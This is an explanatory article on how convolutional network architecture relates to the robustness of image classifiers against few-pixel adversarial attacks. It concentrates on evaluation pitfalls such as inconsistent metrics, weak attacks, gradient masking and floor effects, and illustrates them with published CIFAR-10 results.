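# How Convolutional Network Architecture Affects Robustness to Few-Pixel Attacks, and Why Comparisons Are Hard

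## Convolutional networks, few-pixel attacks and the measures of robustness

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class it covers, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, compute these scores through a series of layers whose numerical weights are learned from labelled images. An adversarial attack alters an image so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, although a person would still recognise the object. A few-pixel attack does this by changing a handful of pixels, each by any amount. Such attacks succeed more often on some networks than on others. One possible explanation is architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the layers. Testing this explanation requires specifying what the networks consist of, what the attacker may do and what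 the experimenter counts.

### The parts of a convolutional network

The data inside a convolutional network form a stack of grids, called a feature map. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) describe a feature map as a W × H × N array, where W is the width, H is the height and N is the number of channels. A colour image is also such an array, with red, green and blue channels.

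A convolutional layer turns one feature map into another by sliding small blocks of weights, the filters, across it. At each position the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, in all channels at once, and adds up the products. An activation function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero, then acts on the sum. In symbols, filter o produces at position (i, j) the value

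c(i, j, o) = max(0, Σ θ(h, w, u, o) · f(r·i + h, r·j + w, u)),

where f is the incoming feature map, θ holds the weights, and the sum runs over the filter's offsets h and w and over the input channels u. Each filter yields one output channel, so the number of filters sets the width of the layer. The number r is the stride, the distance the filter moves at each step; a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the map.

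A pooling layer also shrinks the feature map, but it has no weights to learn. It reduces each small window of a channel to one number. Max-pooling, the most common kind, keeps the largest value in the window. Many older networks end in fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

These parts determine how far a single altered pixel can reach. With a 3×3 filter and stride 1, a pixel away from the border falls under nine filter positions, so changing it can alter nine values in every channel of the first feature map. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) points out that two stacked 3×3 layers cover a 5×5 window of the input and three cover a 7×7 window. After three layers, the change can therefore reach 49 positions. Max-pooling may then remove the change, if another value in the pooling window is larger,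 or pass on the altered value and drop its neighbours. The outcome depends on the weights, so we cannot tell from the geometry alone whether a deeper network is easier or harder to attack.

A skip connection adds the input of a few layers to their output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, write this as y = F(x) + x, where x is the input and F is the function those layers compute. If F is zero, the input passes through unchanged.

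### Six families

Six designs recur in the literature on few-pixel attacks. A family here means a group of networks built on one design.

- **Network in Network**, from Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, follows each ordinary convolution with 1×1 convolutions, which amount to a small network applied at every position. It replaces the fully connected layers at the end with an average over each channel.
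- **VGG**, from Simonyan and Zisserman, is a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions with max-pooling in between and three fully connected layers at the end. Their versions run from 11 to 19 layers with weights.
- **AllConv**, from Springenberg and colleagues, has no max-pooling. Convolutions with stride 2 shrink the map instead.
- **ResNet**, from He and colleagues, adds a skip connection around every two or three layers, which let them train networks of 152 layers on large photographs.
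- **WideResNet**, from Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, is a ResNet with fewer layers and more channels. WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and ten times the channels of the original thin design.
- **DenseNet**, which Gao Huang and colleagues introduced in 2016, stacks feature maps where ResNet adds them. Within a block, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers as extra channels.

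Zagoruyko and Komodakis note that the number of parameters (learned weights) in their networks grows linearly with the number of blocks but with the square of the width. At 40 layers, widening factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters. In VGG, going from 11 to 19 layers raises the count only from 133 to 144 million, because the three fully connected layers hold about 124 million parameters.

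Two papers that both report on "VGG16" may well have tested different networks, because researchers sometimes modify an architecture but keep its name. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) attacked a "VGG16" whose hidden fully connected layers had 2,048 units each, half the original number. Their layer list for "Network in Network" shows three 5×5 convolutions in the middle block, where the original design has one large filter followed by 1×1 convolutions.

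### What the attacker may do

Let x be an image with correct class y and with all its values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the perturbation the attacker adds. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, state the attacker's problem in a form that, with k for the pixel budget, reads

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from the correct class. The L0 norm ‖δ‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of δ, and Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its colour channels changes. The last condition keeps every value within the range of a valid image. The attack maximises the loss to push the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, below zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines success as a negative margin.

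A dense attack, by contrast, may change every pixel, but only slightly. The usual limits are on the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or on the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ. A common L-infinity limit for small images is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Shifting all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by that amount gives δ an L2 norm of about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives √3, about 1.73. The two perturbations have almost the same L2 norm, but one changes the whole image and the other only a single pixel, and there is no obvious reason why a network that withstands one should withstand the other.

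The two sets of permitted perturbations also differ in shape. The average of any two dense perturbations within the limit is also within the limit, so the dense set is convex. The few-pixel set is not, because averaging a change to pixel A with a change to pixel B changes both pixels, which exceeds a budget of one. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the few-pixel set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of k pixels. A 32×32 image has 1,024 such pieces for k = 1 and about 9.3 trillion for k = 5. This shape makes it harder both to attack a network and to prove it safe.

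Some papers limit how many pixels an attacker may change, and others limit how many colour values. A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sparse-RS* that the two kinds of budget define different threat models and cannot be compared directly. An attacker who may change k colour values touches at most k pixels, and one who may change k pixels touches at most 3k colour values, so a budget of k pixels lies somewhere between budgets of k and 3k values. Where it lies depends on the network. Croce and colleagues attacked two ResNets with the same 18-layer design, one trained against dense L2 attacks and the other against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes. With 24 pixels, their attack left the L2-trained network wrong on 85.7% of test images and the L1-trained network wrong on 81.0%, a gap of 4.7 points.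 With 24 colour values, the figures were 63.4% and 38.3%, a gap of 25.1 points.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class chosen beforehand and so succeeds less often. Su and colleagues derived some of their untargeted figures from targeted attacks. They used images from ten classes, tried all nine wrong classes for each image, and counted the image as broken if any attempt worked.

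Finally, attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, usually the class scores and sometimes just the winning label, and has to learn about the network by querying it, where each query is one evaluation. Access affects which harmful images an attack finds within the perturbation budget, not which ones exist, so an attack that finds too few makes a network look safer than it is.

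### Benchmarks and measures

Most experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each a colour image of 32×32 pixels. The usual competition version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Experimenters commonly resize ImageNet images to 224×224, or 50,176 pixels. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, while the same share of a resized ImageNet image is 50 pixels. An attack that changes k pixels therefore alters a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 image, though changes to equal shares may not be equally harmful.

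Measures of robustness start from clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. An attack's success rate is normally the share of those correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, so it includes the mistakes the network makes without an attack.

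The conversion is simple. Out of n test images, a network with clean accuracy A gets An right. An attack with success rate S breaks SAn of them and leaves A(1 − S)n standing, so

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

This holds only if both figures refer to the same images and the success rate excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack. Su and colleagues included such images in one experiment and excluded them from another.

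The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Consider two invented networks, each tested on 1,000 images under the same attack:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 960 | 800 |
| Broken by the attack | 288 | 160 |
| Success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Still correct | 672 | 640 |
| Robust accuracy | 67.2% | 64.0% |

Q is the more robust network by success rate, but P is more robust by robust accuracy. Both figures are valid. Robust accuracy answers the practical question of how many images are still classified correctly under attack, and the success rate measures how easily an attack changes a correct answer. The success rates are harder to compare because they cover different images. Q misclassified 200 images before the attack, and if these were the hard ones, its remaining 800 may have been less vulnerable. Attacking only images that both networks classify correctly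 removes this problem.

Another measure of robustness is the smallest number of pixels in each image whose change causes an error. Robust accuracy at budget k is then the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which this number exceeds k. These counts give the robust accuracy at every budget, which guards against conclusions that hold only at one convenient k. However, an attack finds a sufficient set of pixels without showing that no smaller set would work, so both its count and the resulting robust accuracy are upper bounds. Showing that no permitted change causes an error requires a proof.

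Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies and listed inconsistent evaluation metrics among the field's weaknesses. Readers comparing two papers often have to convert the results to the same measure first, which they can do only if both papers report clean accuracy.

### Where the subject came from

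Research on adversarial images for deep networks began in 2013 with dense perturbations, and attacks that changed fewer pixels followed within a few years. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used the network's gradients to build a "saliency map", which ranks input values by how strongly a change to each would push the output towards a wrong class. They then altered the top-ranked values, which changed about 4% of the pixels in the example that Su and colleagues reproduce. Nina Narodytska and Shiva Kasiviswanathan used a local search over pixels instead of gradients, and changed about 30 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. They also tried changing single pixels, but only as a starting point for the larger attack.

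In 2017, Su and colleagues studied attacks that change a single pixel. Using an evolutionary search that needs only the class scores, they changed the predicted class of between 22.6% and 35.2% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. They tested AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16, which is why these designs still appear in work on few-pixel attacks long after other networks overtook them in accuracy.

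### What it would mean for architecture to cause a difference

Suppose an attack causes a VGG to misclassify 30% of the images it originally classified correctly, and a ResNet to misclassify 20%. The ResNet has skip connections and the VGG doesn't, but the two probably also differ in depth, width, parameter count and training recipe (the data, optimiser, schedule and other choices besides architecture that determine how a network learns). Each of these differences is a potential confound, meaning that it could explain the gap instead of the skip connections.

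The claim that an architectural feature causes a difference in robustness can be tested by changing only that feature and keeping the training recipe, test images and attack the same. The attack's success rate should then change by more than it does between two training runs of the same network from different random starting weights. Skip connections come close to allowing such an experiment. They add no parameters, so He and colleagues could compare networks with and without them at equal depth, width and parameter count, and with almost exactly the same amount of computation. They were studying clean accuracy, but the design would work equally well for robustness.

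Most architectural features are harder to vary on their own. When Springenberg and colleagues replaced the pooling layers of their smallest network with convolutions, its error on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.47% to 10.30%, but its parameter count also rose from 0.9 to 1.28 million. To separate the two changes, they trained a third network that had the additional convolutions and kept its pooling. Its error was 10.21%, so the gain came from the added layers and not from removing the pooling. Studies of few-pixel attacks also need controls of this kind.

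Keeping "the same recipe" can mean using equal settings or putting equal effort into tuning each network. Both meanings are defensible, but they can favour different architectures, because one learning rate may suit some networks better than others. Springenberg and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates for each network, but they settled the schedule on one network and used it for all the rest.

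Clean accuracy poses a harder problem because it depends partly on the architecture, so an experimenter cannot simply hold it fixed. In He and colleagues' comparison of 34-layer networks, skip connections raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.46% to 74.97%. If an attack broke 40% of the correctly classified images in each network, robust accuracy would be 42.9% without skip connections and 45.0% with them. The architecture would have caused that 2.1-point gain, even though correctly classified images would be no harder to attack.

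## How few-pixel attacks search, and how a weak attack distorts a comparison

Even when an experiment varies only one architectural feature, its results depend on the attack used. If the attack misses more adversarial images on one network than on another, the first network will look more robust, whether or not it is. The risk of this error depends on how the attack searches.

### The size of the search

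An attacker with a budget of k pixels has to choose k locations and a colour for each. Each pixel of an ordinary image can take 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours. Many attacks try only the eight corner colours, in which red, green and blue are each either fully off or fully on. Even then the number of options on a 32×32 image grows very quickly:

| Pixel budget k | Ways to choose the locations | Locations and corner colours together |
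|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 3 | about 178 million | about 91 billion |
| 5 | about 9.3 trillion | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

With one pixel, an attacker can try everything in the last column. This search is incomplete because an intermediate colour may succeed where all eight corners fail. With three pixels, exhaustive search is impractical for a whole test set. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest successful perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

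Because the permitted set is not convex, an attack cannot shift its change gradually from one pixel to another and has to switch pixels in a single step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore treats every few-pixel attack as a local search with two rules. A proposal rule suggests a new set of pixels and colours, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search moves there. The published algorithms differ mainly in these rules.

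### Differential evolution

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues keeps a population of 400 candidates. Each candidate has five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A candidate that changes five pixels has 25 numbers. The initial positions are uniformly random, and the initial colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.

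In each generation the algorithm creates 400 children with the formula

child = a + 0.5 · (b − c),

where a, b and c are three different candidates picked at random. If their horizontal positions are 10, 20 and 8, the child's is 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16. The same arithmetic gives its vertical position and its colour. Each child then competes with the parent that has the same index, and the one with the better score survives. In a targeted attack the score is the network's probability for the target class. The search ends after 100 generations at most. Su and colleagues left out crossover, a step in which differential evolution normally mixes the numbers of parent and child.

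At first the candidates lie far apart, so b − c is large and the children land far away. As the survivors gather around promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The formula adds and subtracts pixel positions, which is useful only if neighbouring pixels have similar effects. A full run takes about 40,000 queries. The average number of queries for a successful one-pixel attack ranged from 12,400 on Network in Network to 20,000 on VGG16, which suggests that the same search is not equally thorough on every architecture.

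### Searching with corner colours

CornerSearch, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2019, first tries every corner colour at every pixel, then samples combinations of the most promising single-pixel changes. The first phase alone takes eight queries per pixel, or about 401,000 for a 224×224 image. Croce and colleagues later designed Sparse-RS to work within 10,000 queries in total.

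Sparse-RS starts from k random pixels with random corner colours. At each step it restores some of these pixels to their original values, gives random corner colours to the same number of new pixels, and queries the network once. It keeps the new set if the margin has fallen, and otherwise returns to the old one. The fraction of pixels swapped shrinks on a fixed schedule, so the search covers much of the image early on and later refines a nearly successful set. Zhong and Liu started this fraction at 0.8, so the first steps of a 20-pixel attack exchanged 16 pixels.

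The search succeeds mainly because of its acceptance rule. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified model in which the effects of pixels add up. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels help the attacker and a 20-pixel attack needs 10 of them. A search that tries random single swaps and keeps only those that help takes about 300 steps. If it instead accepts every move, with no useful information about which pixels help, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

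*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random choice of pixels with a ranking. It computes the ranking from the gradients of a second network, called a surrogate, so it needs only the outputs of its target. The attack visits the pixels in that order, tries the eight most extreme colour changes at each and keeps the best. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. The loss can never get worse, and repeated passes end at a point where no single-pixel change helps, although changing two pixels at once still might. The attack also keeps the ranking it computed for the original image, even though the first changes may alter which pixels matter next.

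### Searching with gradients

The standard dense attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and then returns to the nearest permitted image. Croce and Hein's PGD0 adapts this to a pixel budget. After each step, it keeps the k largest pixel changes and undoes the rest. A new pixel can enter the set only if a single step changes it more than a pixel already in the set has been changed in total. Zhong and Liu report that PGD0 is very likely to get stuck.

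Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, handles colours and locations separately. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p (the magnitude) holds a colour change for every pixel, m (the mask) is 1 at the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack gives each pixel a continuous score and derives the mask from the scores. One run goes as follows.

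1. Choose random colour changes and random scores.
2. Squeeze the scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, and set the mask to 1 for the k highest.
3. Compute the loss at x + p ⊙ m, and its gradient.
4. Move the colour changes by a fixed amount, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clip the result to valid colours.
5. Move the scores along their own gradient, treating the selection of the top k as if it were absent, because that operation is not always differentiable.
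6. Stop if the network now gives a wrong answer. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, draw new random scores. Then go back to step 2.

Step 4 has two versions. With the projected gradient, the attack adjusts the colours only at the k pixels in the current mask. With the unprojected gradient, it adjusts the colours at all pixels, weighted by their squeezed scores, so a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a useful colour. The projected version is better at improving a given set of pixels, while the unprojected version is better at exploring other sets.

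Zhong and Liu tested what each part of the attack contributes by running different versions against the same network. PGD0 without restarts left the network's robust accuracy at 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into magnitude and mask weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and drawing new scores whenever the mask stalled lowered it to 18.1%. Since the network did not change, the 40-point difference between the weakest and strongest versions came entirely from the search.

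The σ-zero attack, from Cinà and colleagues, looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. A count of non-zero values jumps from 0 to 1 and gives no direction for improvement. They therefore replace it with the smooth sum

Σ x² / (x² + σ), with σ = 0.001,

where x runs over the changes to the individual colour values. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 0.01 only 0.09. The sum is thus close to a true count for large changes, but it also has a gradient that pushes small ones towards zero.

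At each step, σ-zero adjusts the perturbation to reduce both the margin and this smooth count. It then sets every change below a threshold to exactly zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. If the network still gives a wrong answer, the attack raises the threshold slightly to remove more changes; otherwise it lowers the threshold. Once the network gives a wrong answer, only the count remains in the objective, so the search alternates between causing an error and reducing the number of changes that cause it. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found, measured in colour values rather than pixels.

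Which of these attacks is strongest depends on how they are tested. Cinà and colleagues gave each gradient attack 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000, and σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 fixed-budget configurations. In the newer tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, σ-zero and PGD0 left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images unbroken as an ensemble of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS did. These results need not conflict, because the first tests counted colour values and the second counted pixels, and each attack in the ensemble had 10,000 steps.

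### Why gradients can mislead

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Dense attacks stay fairly close to that condition, since they move each value by a few hundredths at most and recompute the gradient on the way. A few-pixel attack may replace black with white. Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel, v the change to its three colour values, and Δm the true change in the margin. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that

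|Δm − g·v| ≤ 3λ/2,

where λ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes as the pixel's colour changes. The bound assumes that each colour value may move by up to 1. If each moved by only 8/255, the predicted effect g·v would be about 32 times smaller, but the bound on the error would be about 1,000 times smaller. The prediction is therefore much less reliable, relative to its size, for a full change of colour.

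Ordinary parts of a convolutional network can cause such errors. Suppose a max-pooling window holds the values 0.9 and 0.2. The output is 0.9, and a slight change to the 0.2 doesn't affect it, so the gradient there is zero. But a large change to a pixel might raise the 0.2 to 1.5, making it the output. An activation function that replaces negative sums with zero has the same effect, because a sum just below zero has no gradient, but a large enough change will lift it above zero. Two architectures might therefore be equally easy to fool even though one gives a gradient attack much less guidance.

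The measured errors are large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares predicted and true margin changes at points a search reached within 1,000 steps. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks, −0.09 on a standard network, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The sign of the gradient was a better guide. On the nine robust networks, it identified the best of the eight corner colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

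Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attack little or false guidance even though images that would fool the network exist. Zhong and Liu produced a clear case by training an 18-layer ResNet on images generated by Sparse-PGD. With a budget of 20 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 75.9% and 75.3% against the two versions of Sparse-PGD, but only 36.2% against Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients.

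Random search wastes queries when gradients are informative. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD did much better than Sparse-RS on most networks when both had fewer than 1,000 iterations, and that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000. They therefore combined the two methods in Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, and finally Sparse-RS, each for 10,000 iterations. An image counts as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds, and each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

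A single search can be about as effective as an ensemble of attacks, in which some members succeed where others fail. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces GRS, an attack that uses gradients to propose swaps and keeps only those that actually improve the loss. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS came within one point of the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble or beat it, with less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. A variant that accepted every proposed swap left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images unbroken.

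### How a weak attack changes a ranking

Measured robust accuracy equals true robust accuracy plus the share of test images that are breakable but that the attack failed to break. The measured gap between two networks is therefore the true gap plus the difference between their shares of missed images. A weak attack distorts this gap only when it misses a larger share of images on one network than on the other.

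The most extreme example in Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 results is PGD0-A, an 18-layer ResNet trained on images from PGD0. Its clean accuracy is 77.5%. When an attack can change 20 pixels, its accuracy falls to 56.0% against PGD0, 16.5% against CornerSearch (on 1,000 test images), 2.9% against Sparse-RS and 2.4% against the full ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack. Anyone who tested with PGD0 alone would conclude that 72% of its correct answers survive, but at most about 3% do. Relying on PGD0 also reverses a ranking. A second 18-layer ResNet, trained against L1 attacks, looks weaker than PGD0-A under PGD0, with 39.8% accuracy, but under Sparse-AutoAttack its accuracy is 16.9%, compared with 2.4% for PGD0-A.

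Both of those networks have essentially the same architecture, so it was training that obstructed the search. The same results also contain a case that a reader could easily mistake for an effect of architecture. Four of the networks went through training against dense L-infinity attacks of size 8/255. Two have 18 layers, and two are WRN-28-10 networks, which are deeper and much wider. The figures below are percentages, with a budget of 20 pixels for the attacks:

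| Network (training method) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD0 | Robust accuracy, Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (PORT) | 84.6 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| PreActResNet-18 (GD) | 87.4 | 25.2 | 5.3 |
| WRN-28-10 (DM) | 92.4 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| WRN-28-10 (DKL) | 92.2 | 29.3 | 6.1 |

Under PGD0, both large networks score higher than both small ones, which is consistent with the hypothesis that size helps. Under the stronger Sparse-AutoAttack, the two large networks fall between the two small ones. Both patterns remain after dividing each figure by clean accuracy. Because the training methods differ, we can't infer the general effect of size from the table, but the larger networks' apparent advantage depended on the choice of attack.

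Black-box searches can distort comparisons in a similar way. Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with a search that changes one random pixel to a random colour, over and over. They attacked 500 images per network from a modified version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The success rates, again in per cent, were:

| Search | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.70 | 41.72 | 15.57 |
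| Differential evolution | 68.71 | 71.66 | 63.53 |

Random search makes VGG16 look 34 points more robust than AllConv. Differential evolution reduces the gap to 5 points and reverses the order of AllConv and Network in Network. Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 attempts per image but also report 80,000 evaluations for both searches, so it is unclear how weak the random search was.

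The probable reason is that harmful pixels are rarer on VGG16, though they exist on most of its images. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of images are breakable on each of two networks. On network A, 80 of the 8,192 single-pixel corner changes break such an image, and on network B only 4 do. A search that makes 100 random attempts will then succeed on 43.8% of images for A and 3.3% for B. With 8,192 random attempts, the figures are 70.0% and 68.7%. The scarcity of harmful pixels on B is real and would be valuable against accidental pixel faults, but it offers almost no protection from an attacker with enough queries.

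Equal query budgets therefore do not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same budget may be ample for one architecture and too small for another. Longer computing time does not guarantee a stronger attack either. On one network and 1,000 images, Zhong and Liu's implementation of PGD0 ran for 750 minutes and Sparse-RS for 59, yet PGD0 failed on far more images. A more useful check is to increase the number of queries until the success rate levels off on every network, and to repeat the test with a different kind of attack.

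Some search failures are visible without a second attack. Any change that is possible with k pixels is also possible with a larger budget, so true vulnerability cannot fall as the budget grows, and if the measured success rate falls, the search is at fault. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, observed this kind of failure with an attack that limits the sum of all changes. When they also capped each change at 4/255, its success rate on one ImageNet network rose from 63.50% to 67.25%, although the cap only removes options. Su and colleagues' figures of 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five may be a mild case of this. Their text attributes both figures to AllConv, but their table's caption attributes the second to Network in Network.

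### Benchmarks for the attacks themselves

Weak attacks are so common that several groups have built benchmarks to find them. *AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations under equal conditions. Very few outperform the rest, and the tests revealed bugs that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. Two studies that both report using "PGD" may therefore have used attacks of quite different strength.

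*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains how the benchmark scores an attack. For each network, the benchmark plots robust accuracy against perturbation size for every attack, then draws a curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each size. An attack scores well if the area between its curve and this lowest curve is small. The benchmark then aggregates the scores over a range of networks and ranks attacks separately for each norm, including L0. The aggregate score helps in choosing an attack, but a comparison of architectures also requires the score on each network, because an attack with a good average may still be weak on one network.

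In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) extend the method to ensembles and choose how many queries each member should receive. They point out that high robust accuracy against a fixed set of attacks may mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and that we cannot tell which from the figure alone. They therefore measure how far an ensemble falls short of the best result from the whole pool of attacks. This still compares the ensemble only with known attacks, and proving robustness requires a formal verifier such as *FocusBranch* (2026).

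### The floor effect

A strong attack can also make a comparison uninformative through the floor effect, in which accuracies fall so close to zero that differences in robustness no longer show. Zhong and Liu's standard ResNet-18 classifies 93.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, its accuracy falls to 0.5% with a budget of 10 pixels and to 0.0% with 15 or 20. Another standard architecture could also score 0.0% at 20 pixels without being equally robust, since one of the two might fail after two changed pixels and the other after twelve.

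Choosing a weaker attack does not solve the problem. Against the same ResNet-18 at 20 pixels, PGD0 leaves 0.4% of images correctly classified, CornerSearch 1.2%, and SparseFool, an older gradient attack, 17.5%. A table of SparseFool results for several standard networks might show a wide spread at 20 pixels. But if the ensemble can fool every network on every image, the true robust accuracy is zero for all of them, and the spread comes entirely from images that SparseFool missed.

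Researchers who compare standard networks have to use small budgets instead, perhaps one to five pixels on CIFAR-10, where even a strong attack fails on a substantial share of the images. Testing at a single small budget may not be enough, because the more robust of two networks at one budget can be the less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting robust accuracy over the whole range of budgets. When they moved away from the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. That result concerns dense attacks, but rankings under a pixel budget could be unstable too.

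The other option is to report the smallest number of pixel changes needed to cause a misclassification for each image. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, did this for standard ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10. They first found the smallest budget at which Sparse-RS caused misclassification of every test image that the network had originally classified correctly. It was 10 pixels for the ResNet and 7 for the VGG. This number depends entirely on the hardest image, and it can differ even between two networks of the same design. Zhong and Liu's ResNet-18 still classified 0.5% of images correctly at 10 pixels.

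Averages over all images are less sensitive to one hard case, but a weak attack can still distort them. Césaire and colleagues also ran the Brendel & Bethge attack, which searches along the boundary between right and wrong answers for the closest misclassified image. It needed to change 8.33 colour values on average for the ResNet and 5.30 for the VGG. SparseFool, which approximates that boundary as flat, needed 36.48 for the ResNet and 67.71 for the VGG. The VGG would be almost twice as robust as the ResNet by SparseFool's averages, but the ResNet is more robust by the stronger attack's averages. SparseFool's medians were 9 for the ResNet and 8 for the VGG, the same order as with the stronger attack. A minority of images on which SparseFool changed very many values must have pulled up its average for the VGG.

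## Network families compared on CIFAR-10

The most direct way to test whether architecture affects robustness is to run the same attack on one trained network from each of several families. Several studies did this on CIFAR-10 between 2017 and 2022. Most of the networks in these early studies date from 2013 to 2017, and the studies relied on single evolutionary searches, whereas a careful tester would now use an ensemble of attacks.

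### One pixel, two sets of test images

Su and colleagues trained an AllConv, a Network in Network and a VGG16, and ran their one-pixel attack in two separate tests. The first test used 500 images from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on the competition site Kaggle. That version has 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or sprinkled with bad pixels by a procedure that Kaggle has not released. The second test used 500 images from the original test set. The figures are percentages:

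| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (first test) | 85.6 | 87.2 | 83.3 |
| Success rate, altered images | 68.71 | 71.66 | 63.53 |
| Success rate, original images | 22.60 | 35.20 | 31.40 |
| Targeted success rate, altered images | 19.82 | 23.15 | 16.48 |
| Targeted success rate, original images | 3.41 | 4.78 | 5.63 |

VGG16 is the most robust of the three on the altered images. On the original images AllConv takes first place, almost nine points ahead of VGG16, and Network in Network is last in both tests. The success rates also fall by between a half and two thirds. It is tempting to put all of this down to the images, but five things changed between the tests:

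- The original images contain much less noise, and the networks classify them with more confidence.
- The first test included images that the network already misclassified, while the second used only correctly classified ones.
- Su and colleagues removed a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from the first layer of AllConv, then retrained all three networks to similar accuracy.
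- They derived the first test's untargeted figures from targeted attacks, and ran a true untargeted attack in the second.
- The first search continued until the target class reached a probability of 90%. The second stopped as soon as the target class overtook the original one.

Some of these changes explain little of the difference. If the networks had their usual accuracy on the first sample, and every image they misclassified before the attack counted as a success, leaving those images out would lower the success rates only to 63.4%, 67.5% and 56.2%, still far above those in the second test. The switch to a true untargeted attack also explains little, because when Su and colleagues made nine targeted attacks on each of 300 original images, the success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% were close to those in the table. The new stopping rule mainly affects how confident the wrong answers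 are.

The attack's success rate on VGG16 halved between the two tests, although the architecture stayed the same. The remaining possible causes are the change of images and the retraining of the networks, and the two tests cannot separate them. Su and colleagues conclude that the relative robustness of networks can depend on whether they classify the images with high or low confidence.

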